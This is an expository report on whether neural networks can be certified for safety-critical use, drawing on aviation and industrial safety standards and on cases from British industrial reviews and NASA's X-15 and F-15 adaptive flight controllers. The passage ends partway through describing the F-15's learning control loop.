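# Are Neural Networks Engineered Well Enough for Safety-Critical Use? Transparency, Verification and Adaptation in Eight Cases

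## What safety-critical engineering asks and how neural networks are built

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can directly cause death, serious injury or major damage. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, a chemical plant's shutdown system, an infusion pump and a car's brakes. Software has run in such systems for decades, and engineers have developed standards for deciding when a program is fit to use in them. To build a neural network, developers choose a general mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs match a collection of examples. The developers do not write the rules the network follows. Neural networks already read medical scans and help to drive cars, and manufacturers want to use them in aircraft too. But most of the standards date from a time when people wrote every line of a program,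 and engineers and regulators have not settled whether networks can meet them, or meet something equally good.

### Hazards and integrity levels

Safety work on a new system begins before anyone has designed it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, gives the usual definitions of a hazard as a potential source of harm and of risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. To find the hazards, a team checks each function of the system against guidewords such as "none", "too much", "too late" and "opposite". For example, a relief valve that should open when the pressure in a vessel passes 10 bar may stay shut, open too late, or open when the pressure is normal, and each of these failures has different consequences. Engineers also work backwards from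 an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it (a fault tree), or forwards from the failure of each component to its effects.

The severity of the worst outcome then determines how strictly everyone must work. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for airliner makers, sorts failures into classes by severity and gives a probability that each class should not exceed. Aviation software has a matching development assurance level (DAL), from D up to A.

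| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour, roughly | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries; a less efficient crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

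To get the one-in-a-billion figure, the International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours, assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allows each a hundredth of that rate. The FAA adds a non-numerical rule that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe.

The international standard IEC 61508 sets out a parallel scheme for industrial plant, with safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints its figures. For a system in continuous use, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 means fewer than one in 100 million hours. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, like the relief valve, the limit is set per demand, and at SIL 4 it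 is one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

The obvious way to show that a system meets such a figure is to run it for a long time and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a tester has seen no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so lucky a run would have had only a 5% chance:

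(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A claim of one failure in 100,000 trials therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A claim of one failure in a billion hours needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years. The IEC 61508 table that Daniels and Tudor reprint gives the same numbers of trials and hours for SIL 4, and numbers about 50% higher for 99% confidence.

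Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this case against statistical testing in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. At that rate, a tester would wait on average about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To see whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the target sooner, they used failure data from six programs, fitted a line to how the failure rate fell as bugs were removed, and extended it to the target. Finding the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

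One failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, but the calculation still holds. Repairing the fault restarts the count, because the repaired program is a new program. The trials must also resemble real use. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If someone had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, until 29 February 2020.

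Aviation therefore assigns no measured failure rate to software. Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C, the document authorities use to approve airliner software, that a failure rate should not be inferred from the level to which a program was developed. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and lets the manufacturer show instead that its engineers worked with a rigour that matches the severity of a failure. Levy and Perl (2026) claim too much in *Bounding the Black Box* when they cite aviation as proof that very complex systems can meet a verifiable threshold of one in a billion. That number applies to the failure condition of the aircraft, and the evidence for the software's share of it is the quality of the engineers' work.

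### From requirement to test

In that work, engineers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, design a program to satisfy them, write the code, and test the code against the requirements. For the relief valve, one requirement might be that the valve opens whenever the pressure exceeds 10 bar. A line of code would compare the pressure with 10, and the test records would include runs at 9.9 and 10.1 bar. Traceability means being able to follow the links between these steps in both directions, so that a reviewer can start from a requirement and find the code and tests for it, or start from a line of code and find the reason it exists.

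Tests written from requirements can miss code that no requirement calls for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how structural coverage addresses this problem. Engineers run the requirement-based tests and measure how much of the program's code the tests exercise. If some code never ran, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something nobody wanted.

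How much this reveals depends on the measure. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example with two statements. The first divides *z* by *x* if *x* is greater than 1 and *y* is 0, and the second adds 1 to *z* if *z* is 2 or *y* is greater than 1. A test with *x* = 2, *y* = 0 and *z* = 4 runs both and ends with *z* = 3. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first statement, the same test would still run both and end with *z* = 3. Exposing the mistake would take another test, such as one that changes *y* to 1.

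Stricter levels therefore require more thorough testing. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A they must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own, a criterion called MC/DC. Testing every combination of inputs would be more thorough, but a decision with *n* inputs has 2^*n* combinations, while MC/DC can be met with about *n* + 1 tests. Avionics code has contained expressions with more than 36 conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years.

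As evidence that rigour of this kind delivers safety, Levy and Perl point out that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, but it leaves out software that met its requirements when the requirements were wrong, as happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, are more cautious. They had once paraphrased the aviation position as demanding a tiny failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They argue that good practice is a reasonable way to get good software but does not guarantee an ultra-low failure rate, and that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. They agree with Daniels and Tudor that testing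 before service cannot establish such a rate, but Daniels and Tudor would drop failure rates, while Littlewood and Strigini would keep them and be open about how little confidence the evidence supports.

A system is "acceptable" in this field if it meets a stated level of risk, with a stated kind of evidence. It does not have to be perfect. The IET observes that air travel would be impossible if engineers could use only fully predictable technology that always failed safe. The FAA calls its own probabilities "guidelines for acceptable risk" and treats meeting them as part of the evidence, which may not be enough. The developer usually sets out the whole structured argument, with its evidence, in a safety case for one particular use. Where the evidence cannot settle the question, Littlewood and Strigini think the decision to go ahead is rightly a social and political one about how much risk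 to bear. Levy and Perl's main complaint about AI regulation is that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main US framework sets a numerical level of acceptable risk.

### How developers make a network

The developers of a network start from data, usually thousands or millions of inputs, each paired with the right answer. They then choose an architecture, meaning how many artificial neurons the network has and how they connect. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results with an offset, and applies a simple function *g* to the sum:

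output = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

A common choice of *g* turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are worthless at first.

To improve them the developers need a loss function, a single number for how wrong the network is. For a network *f* with weights *w* and *N* examples, it might be the average squared error:

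*L*(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) − *y*ᵢ)².

Training repeatedly computes how *L* would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers *L*: *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*). Training does not determine the step size, η, or several other settings, such as the number of layers. Developers choose these by trying different values and comparing the results on a second set of examples, the validation set.

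Developers should leave a third set, the test set, unused until the end. A network with enough weights can overfit, matching its training examples closely but doing badly on new ones. The validation score also overstates the network's performance, because the developers used that score to choose the network. Only examples used for neither training nor selection give a fair estimate of generalisation, the network's performance on new inputs. The IET suggests separate teams for development and testing.

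In practice developers repeat this loop many times, collecting more data where the network does badly and training it again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how this does not fit aviation's procedures, in which each phase ends with documents and a review before the next begins. That difficulty is partly administrative, but there are deeper ones with the chain itself.

### Where the chain breaks

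Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the breaks from the point of view of three aerospace companies in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The breaks are easiest to see if the relief valve is controlled by a network trained on recordings of pressure and other sensor readings labeled "open" or "closed".

The first problem is with the requirement. The developers can still write that the valve must open above 10 bar, and can demand recordings from the whole range of pressures, but the figure of 10 is only implicit in the labels and appears nowhere else in the training procedure. If the highest "closed" example is at 9.6 bar and the lowest "open" one is at 10.3, training may put the boundary anywhere in between. The trained network may also rely on something else that happened to accompany high pressure in the recordings, such as the vibration of a pump.

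Neural networks also lack traceability. In the hand-written program, a reviewer can point to the comparison with 10. In the network, whatever corresponds to it is spread across the weights, and each weight contributes to the answers for many different inputs. Nobody can name the requirement that a given weight serves, or find the weights that serve none. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier European study that called the link between requirement and implementation statistical. The 2026 paper also attributes the problem to non-determinism, the possibility that one input gives different outputs on different occasions. That applies to systems that pick their outputs partly at random, as many chatbots do. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that its outputs are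 neither random nor unpredictable. They are hard to trace because nobody wrote down the reasons for them.

Structural coverage, which is meant to expose unwanted behaviour in code, fails most completely for neural networks. The code that runs a network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and the same lines run whatever the input. Every neuron also contributes to every output to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. A network with random weights would score as well as a trained one, so the score gives no information about unwanted behaviour.

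That leaves testing on held-out data, where the 3/*n* rule applies. If a network gets all of 10,000 independent test examples right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3 in 10,000 per input. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a program handling ten inputs a second, their target for a ten-hour flight implies fewer than 3 failures in 10^15 inputs. The two figures are eleven orders of magnitude apart, although the comparison is harsh because a well-designed system can tolerate an isolated wrong answer. Conventional software has the same gap, which its developers fill with requirements, traces and coverage, but these methods no longer work for a network. The committee drafting aviation's machine-learning standard started from a list of such gaps in 2021.

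### Four themes

Researchers have looked for other evidence to use instead since at least 2003, when safety criteria for neural networks were published. Much of the discussion falls under four themes, each concerned with a different question about a design. No single technique seems sufficient. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a systematic review which found that formal verification, restrictions on the architecture and runtime monitors (simpler components that check a network's behaviour during use) each satisfy only some of the objectives for certification.

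**Explainability** is the ability to give people useful and reliable information about how a network reached its output. It could help someone notice that the valve network had learned pump vibration instead of pressure. The European regulator, EASA, distinguishes explanations for engineers and auditors, who have time to study them, from explanations for pilots and other users, who may have only seconds. Reliability matters as much as clarity because a plausible but false explanation could be worse for the user than no explanation.

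**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a network or system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof shows that *f*(*x*) lies in a safe set *S* for all *x* in a set *X*. For example, it could show that the answer is "open" for every pressure from 10.1 to 15 bar, whatever the other sensors read within their ranges. A proof covers untested inputs, so the 3/*n* rule does not limit it. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) names two obstacles: the methods scale badly to large networks, and many important properties have no formula. An engineer can define a range of pressures exactly, but not the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

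**Stability** matters for networks that control something. It means that errors stay bounded or die away instead of growing. If each step multiplies an error by 0.9, almost nothing is left of it after 50 steps, but at 1.1 it grows more than a hundredfold. A network can drive a system out of control even if each answer is nearly right, because each answer changes the next input. Stability therefore requires more than robustness, which is how little an output degrades under small or adverse changes to the input. Control engineers often express safety as a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters them.

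**Online learning** is training that continues while the system is in use. Offline learning ends before deployment and leaves the network frozen. The FAA calls these "learning" and "learned" AI. The question is whether a network may keep changing in use and, if so, who checks the changes. A network that adapts could compensate for a worn part or a damaged wing. But a test result or proof normally applies to only one set of weights, so if they change, the developers have to show that it still holds. The FAA plans to start with networks that stay fixed after deployment. EASA will at first accept only offline learning from labelled examples, and won't accept even that at the two strictest levels, A and B. Its planned substitute for the broken chain, which it calls learning assurance, also starts from a network that has stopped learning.

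## Industrial plant and machinery: the British review of 2001 and the standards since

Engineers were already using neural networks near industrial hazards in the 1990s. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a review by Paulo Lisboa, *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*. Two years later, Kurd and Kelly cited it as an extensive survey in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* and named medicine, process control and defence as typical areas of use. They wrote that networks in safety-critical systems had only given advice. For example, a network might warn an operator of abnormal pressure in a vessel, but a person or a conventional device decided whether to open the relief valve. Kurd and Kelly attributed this restriction to the lack of any convincing argument that a network was safe enough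 to act on its own.

British researchers disagreed about what such an argument would need. One group thought careful development and statistical testing could supply most of it, but Kurd and Kelly thought someone would also have to analyse what the network had learned.

### An inspection of two networks

A joint project of Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses safety and software, took the more optimistic view. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997) wrote guidelines for networks that sort inputs into classes or estimate a number, which they put at 70–80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control. The guidelines would let an assessor of conventional software assess these networks too.

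The group began by separating the program that runs a network from the weights. The program is small and conventional, so existing methods can certify it. The group compared it to a compiler, and the trained weights to the machine code that a compiler produces. Since people can't read the weights, they have to assess them statistically. The group thought this might even be an advantage, because safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure. Statistical testing can show that a network meets a modest limit, but under the 3/*n* rule a strict limit would require too many tests.

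The guidelines treat the training data as part of the program, to be controlled like other project documents. Developers should record the random numbers that start each training run, so that others can repeat it, and should train several times from different starting points, because a single run can settle on a poor solution. They should also check in use whether each new input resembles the training data. With several sensors, this takes more than checking each reading against its usual range. A vessel may often be hot in the training data, and often at low pressure, but never both at once, and the network's answer for that combination would be close to a guess.

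The assessors tried the guidelines on two real projects. One was Questar, a product that detects sleep disorders from recordings of brain activity. Clinicians had marked up these recordings by hand in 30-second steps, which took about an hour for one night's sleep. Questar scored wakefulness every second and needed 10 seconds for the whole night. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, with 7,200 samples and trials under clinical conditions. But they had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and had not asked clinicians how serious each kind of mistake would be. The network also tended to label unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the product did not monitor for such data. The developers had added confidence estimates for the network's answers, but these were also unreliable on new data.

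The other project was a prototype for engine control. Engine controllers look up ignition timing and fuel volume in tables that engineers fill in by experiment, and usually estimate values between the table entries with straight lines. The network was meant to replace the straight lines with a smooth surface. Its developers had listed their objectives without ranking them. They had also used a squared-error loss, which suits measurements that are equally noisy everywhere, without checking whether theirs were. The assessors had difficulty tracing design features to requirements.

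Nabney and colleagues concluded from these cases that developers who work methodically should be able to verify a network about as effectively as conventional software, which goes well beyond their evidence. One of the two projects was Aston's own and had reached only the feasibility stage, and the assessment did not test either network against an integrity level. Even if Questar had got all 7,200 samples right, and the samples had been independent, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 4 in 10,000. The group did acknowledge that there were few useful tests of data quality, that rules of thumb were not good enough for the highest integrity levels, and that the project had not addressed questions about the stability of networks inside a control loop.

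Nabney and colleagues' more lasting finding was that both teams, though technically strong, had neglected documentation, specification and the testing of assumptions. They blamed this on three things: the technology was new, standards were lacking, and many developers were academics with little experience of commercial software. They expected these problems to pass.

### Four goals for a safety argument

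Kurd and Kelly's criticism would apply even to a fully documented project. They wrote that most work on "safe" networks had tried to improve performance on test data, but good test performance is not a safety argument. They gave the example of ensembles, in which developers train several networks in different ways and combine their answers. Ensembles often make fewer errors on a test set, but nobody can determine what function each network performs.

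Suppose a test set for the relief valve has 100,000 pressure readings, of which only 10 are above 10 bar. A network that always outputs "closed" would score 99.99% but fail every time the valve was needed. A test score averages over all the inputs, so the common ones count most, whereas hazard analysis starts from the dangerous failure. Developers can reduce this problem by testing more high-pressure readings, but they can only add such tests for hazards they have already thought of. Kurd and Kelly argued that the other hazards are hard to find when nobody can analyse the network.

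They therefore proposed four goals which, if met, would support the claim that a network is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Kurd and Kelly require the network to map inputs to outputs correctly, though it may cover only part of the intended function if developers have identified and controlled the hazards in that part. This is their most demanding goal because they do not accept evidence from feeding in inputs and watching the outputs. They want developers to choose architectures in which each weight or group of weights has a meaning that an analyst can check.

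The network's behaviour must be predictable and repeatable, even while it learns. Networks can forget old examples as they train on new ones. If the valve network kept training through a year of normal operation, it might lose its response to high pressure. Under this goal, a valid answer must stay valid after further learning, for example through limits, set by hazard analysis, that learning may not cross.

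Kurd and Kelly include an optional goal that the network tolerate faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the set for which it was specified. The network could detect and suppress them, or move to a safe state. The goal is optional because in some applications other equipment can guarantee valid inputs.

Finally, the network must not create hazardous outputs, whatever the input. Developers could put bounds on the output or add a runtime monitor. This is the easiest of the four to build, but bounds alone would not protect the relief valve, because "closed" is a permitted output that is dangerous only when the pressure is high. A monitor would have to measure the pressure and compare it with 10 bar. It would then be doing the job of a conventional relief valve, and the plant would not need the network.

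The paper did not develop the arguments needed to show that a real network meets these goals. It also noted that the restrictions needed for a safety argument may remove the advantages that made a network attractive. For example, a network restricted to offline learning would behave repeatably in use, but it could no longer adapt.

### What IEC 61508 permits

A manufacturer of industrial safety equipment has to satisfy IEC 61508, which grades software techniques at each SIL. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels. The table entry is for AI used in "fault correction", but practitioners read it as covering AI in general. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself around a failed component, has the same grades. Neither entry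 describes a trained network that decides when to open a valve, so the standard gives little guidance to someone who wants to build one.

IEC 61508's "not recommended" grade discourages a technique without quite banning it. The standard uses the same grades for how independent an assessor should be, and in that context the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023) explains that a developer who adopts something "positively not recommended" should give a detailed rationale. According to the IET, however, current practice under IEC 61508 does not allow AI components to implement safety functions directly. A developer could write a rationale, but would have no accepted method to base it on.

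The Association's guide also reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard, which helps to locate the disagreement between the two British groups:

| Rigour | Kind of evidence | Suggested minimum for |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Limited objective criteria or none, such as field trials or black-box testing based on judgement | SIL 1 and 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as tests with coverage measures | SIL 3, where available |
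| R3 | Systematic reasoning, such as formal proof or an architecture that guarantees the property | SIL 4, as the highest rigour available |

Tests on held-out data, with a target fixed in advance, are better than the weakest evidence on this scale. They might be enough at SIL 1 or 2, where the approach of Nabney and colleagues looks reasonable. Kurd and Kelly wanted to use networks in "highly-dependable roles", which, judging by the scale, seem to need the analysis they asked for.

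### Sorting AI by technology and use

In 2024 the two bodies behind most international technical standards published a report on how to bring AI into this scheme. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, classifies an application in two ways. The usage level depends on what the AI does. The relief valve could involve AI at any level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
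|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network decides when the valve opens |
| A2 | Part of the system, without automated decisions | A network looks for wear in the pressure sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to write the valve's control code |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for a pressure display |
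| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network runs the plant and so affects how often the pressure gets too high |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect | A network on an isolated computer forecasts energy use |

The technology class depends on whether engineers know how to assure the AI. In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing safety standards. In Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. One product can contain components from different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

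The report refers developers of Class I technology to existing standards at every usage level. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers must put together for their own case. Class III technology has no known route at those levels. At level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function, existing risk-reduction methods are enough for all three classes.

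Level D is also the only level at which the classification table allows online learning. ISO/IEC warn that further learning undermines earlier tests, gives more weight to common observations, and can make a model overlook rare but critical conditions, the only ones in which a relief valve operates. In a later, less strict passage, they ask only for very careful consideration before anyone uses adaptive systems at levels A to C.

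Developers set requirements for a Class II network at three stages: acquiring the data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage they choose the properties they want, then methods to achieve them, then criteria for accepting the result. For the valve network, they might require a minimum number of high-pressure readings in the data and a limit on how uncertain an output may be. They must then make an overall argument that these criteria fit the plant's general standard of acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

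This scheme is a real improvement on a table entry that only discourages AI. Its usage levels separate risks that the older discussion of "advisory" and other roles ran together. Its weak point is the boundary between Class II and Class III, which depends on whether additional methods are good enough to control the risk. A developer and a regulator are likely to disagree about that, and the classification has no threshold for settling it. It also does not refer to SILs, so a network in a SIL 1 alarm and one in a SIL 3 shutdown system could have the same class and usage level.

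Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that TR 5469 wrongly pictures an AI system as an algorithm that consults a store of knowledge and returns something like a prediction. An adaptive controller, such as the one in NASA's experimental F-15, sends a machine commands that change what its sensors report next. Ladkin concludes that the report's considerations don't apply as they stand to such controllers. Part of his criticism concerns wording that differs from the adopted 2024 text, which describes a model and its parameters rather than an algorithm that queries a model. But he is right about feedback. The 2024 text includes a note that its main diagram omits the loops that arise when an AI system changes the situation it is responding to. Such loops are common in process control, and in 1997 Nabney and colleagues had left them for later work.

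### From guidance to requirements

TR 5469 is informative, so it sets no requirements that anyone could comply with or breach. Ladkin points out that courts may still take such a document as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. ISO and IEC approved work in September 2023 on a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn it into requirements. The IET's 2024 guidance gave 2026 as the planned publication date and described the content as preliminary requirements for AI in safety applications. The automation engineers' society ISA (2024) presented a route from TS 22440 to a European standard and then to a harmonised one, which manufacturers could use to show that a product complies with EU law. The same presentation calls IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated".

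While that work went on, the IET gave engineers advice under ten headings, which it calls pillars of assurance, from hazard analysis and data to maintenance and law. On design, it mainly recommends putting a deterministic, rule-based layer around the AI to stop it from acting outside safe limits. The IET thinks AI could help control things that engineers could not control before, but doubts that anyone could trust AI enough to let it replace a conventional safety system.

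Even with the conventional safety system in place, a network can add risk by increasing what the IET calls demand. The frequency of accidents is roughly the number of demands on the safety system per year, multiplied by the probability that it fails on each demand. Suppose a relief valve fails once in 1,000 demands. If the pressure gets too high once a year, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If a network takes over the running of the plant and lets the pressure get too high ten times a year, an accident happens about once in 100 years, even though the valve is as reliable as before. Usage level C therefore needs its own requirements.

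The IET also lists inputs that could arrive when another part of the system fails and inputs that an attacker could construct, as well as those expected in normal operation. It adds that data can drift as seasons change or sensors age. Developers who find unexpected drift should retrain and retest the network, and update the safety case, before the network returns to service.

British industry is adopting AI without waiting for the standards. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports 247 uses of AI from 14 sectors, collected in an anonymous survey. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* lists these uses in four groups. They include maintenance, safety management, the monitoring of workers, and the control of machinery, robots and industrial processes. The survey shows that engineers now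 consider AI for control as well as advice, though some of the systems surveyed were still in development and the total does not show how many could cause harm by themselves. Respondents' knowledge of how to assure these systems was uneven.

The survey also casts doubt on whether an advisory role is safe. HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* lists risks including workers who rely too much on AI and pay less attention, staff who lose their skills, and systems that fail to alert the operator. An operator who stops watching the pressure gauge because a network monitors it is no longer an independent check on the network. Operators can also trust a system too little. In an ISO/IEC example, a driver takes over from an automated car because it is going slowly for no obvious reason, unaware that there is black ice on the road.

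In a separate presentation, Chambers (2025) proposed that industry adapt the methods it already uses to analyse hazards, including guidewords, failure-mode analysis and fault trees. This would let plant engineers deal with unfamiliar problems, such as dependence on training data, in a familiar way. HSE has not adopted the proposal as policy. One of the methods, layer of protection analysis, is hard to apply to a neural network. Engineers list the independent protections against an accident and multiply their probabilities of failure. If an alarm fails once in 10 demands and a relief valve once in 1,000, both fail together once in 10,000. To include a network in this calculation, engineers need its probability of failure and a reason to believe that it won't fail at the same moment as the other layers. If the network and the valve's controller read the same sensor, a fault in that sensor could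 make both fail together, and the calculated probability would be too low.

According to Cedrec's *HSE's regulatory approach to AI*, HSE's broader aim is for employers to eventually manage AI like any other workplace risk, reducing it so far as is reasonably practicable. The nuclear regulator is at an earlier stage. It commissioned NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) to consider how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations, and the report lists areas that need more research.

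### The early complaints today

Nabney and colleagues' complaint that no standards existed now holds only in part, because developers have detailed guidance on specification, data and documentation. A new project that set its targets late, as Questar did, would be going against published advice. But developers may not follow that advice, given what the HSE survey found about knowledge of assurance.

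The standards bodies have mostly avoided the problem of meeting Kurd and Kelly's goal of repeatable behaviour. They confine online learning to places where it can do no harm, since a network that stops learning cannot forget anything. Engineers similarly guard against hazardous outputs by surrounding the network with conventional protection. Both measures are sensible for plant that people have to run now. But they make the system safe without establishing that the network itself is safe, and they help little where no simple rule can replace the network.

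Engineers have made some technical progress towards the goal of correct mapping. In 1997 Nabney and colleagues considered formal proof of a network's correctness generally impractical. By 2023 engineers had carried out a formal verification case study on a neural network controller for a cooling tower at the Large Hadron Collider, according to CERN's *BE-ICS activities*. Verification remains a problem for larger networks. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems* (Perez-Cerrolaza, 2023) lists the black-box nature of AI and the difficulty of showing that its specification is correct and complete among the main obstacles to meeting current safety standards. ISO/IEC accept that the parameters of a neural network are often too complex for people to understand or verify.

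No one has turned good test performance into a safety argument. In 2024 the IET thought testing alone was unlikely to show that an AI system meets even the failure rates in existing standards. It suggested adding arguments based on analysis, as Kurd and Kelly had in 2003.

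## A neural network that learned in flight: NASA's F-15 experiments

Industrial standards keep learning networks away from safety functions, but in 2006 NASA let a neural network continue learning while it helped control a piloted fighter aircraft. The aim was to help aircraft survive damage. Pilots have occasionally landed badly damaged aircraft, but *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, attributes most of these landings to great skill and great luck. The team hoped that a self-adjusting controller would require less of both. Online learning is attractive here because nobody can collect training data in advance for every way a tail might break.

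NASA called the project the Intelligent Flight Control System. Most of what is known about it comes from NASA's own engineers, who reported both the flights in which learning helped and those in which it made the aircraft harder to fly.

### An earlier adaptive aircraft

Engineers built self-adjusting controllers long before they used neural networks in them. One of the three X-15 rocket planes, which together made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968, had an adaptive controller. It adjusted the gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error. High gain gives precise control, but too much makes an aircraft oscillate. The controller therefore kept raising the gain until it detected an oscillation starting, then lowered it. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two.

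On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's controls during a climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive, but the adaptive controller then began to oscillate and prevented him from recovering further. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced most of this sequence in a simulation by making one control surface 80% less effective. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight safely, and they concluded that with such a controller all 200 flights would have been safe. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one assumed failure and their model did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin.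 A better controller also would not have corrected a misleading instrument, and Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, blame failures of instruments and electrical power as well, along with a cockpit design that contributed to the pilot's decisions.

### A network trained on the ground

The F-15 project began more cautiously, with a network that had finished learning before take-off. A flight controller uses numbers such as how strongly the nose pitches for each extra degree of angle between the wing and the oncoming air. These numbers change with speed and with the positions of the control surfaces, and engineers usually store them in large tables. In the first generation of the F-15 system, a trained network replaced the tables and used less memory. Tech Briefs reported that the first flights ended in April 1999 and that the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional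 controls.

Tech Briefs also listed good handling among the objectives attained, but *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes the handling in pitch as degraded. The developers had trained the network on data for an earlier version of the aircraft, which had square engine nozzles instead of round ones, and nobody noticed until the flights were over. A table made from those data would have been just as wrong, so the mistake reflects poor control of data more than a problem with neural networks. Nabney and colleagues had this kind of mistake in mind when they asked developers to manage training data as carefully as a program.

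When the project resumed in 2001, the team left the mistake in place to see whether online learning would find it. During flights in 2003, an algorithm estimated the aircraft's characteristics from its movements. A second network learned corrections to the first network from the estimates that passed a set of confidence checks. In two 15-second manoeuvres, the algorithm's corrections to the most important number were 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the original value. Another correction was less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. In simulation, the corrections improved the predicted pilot rating by more than two points on a ten-point scale.

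However, the second network's output was only recorded and sent to the ground. The flights showed that the system could detect a mistake in its own data, but they gave no direct evidence of how the aircraft would behave with that network connected to its controls.

### Learning inside the control loop

The second generation made that connection. It did not try to work out what was wrong with the aircraft, and simply adjusted the controls until the errors shrank. The loop ran 80 times a second:

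1. A reference model calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick.
2. A controller used simplified equations of flight to choose surface positions that should produce this response.
3. Sensors measured the real response, and ordinary feedback corrected the difference, using its present size, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
4. The network added a further correction, and a learning rule changed its weights if the difference was large enough.

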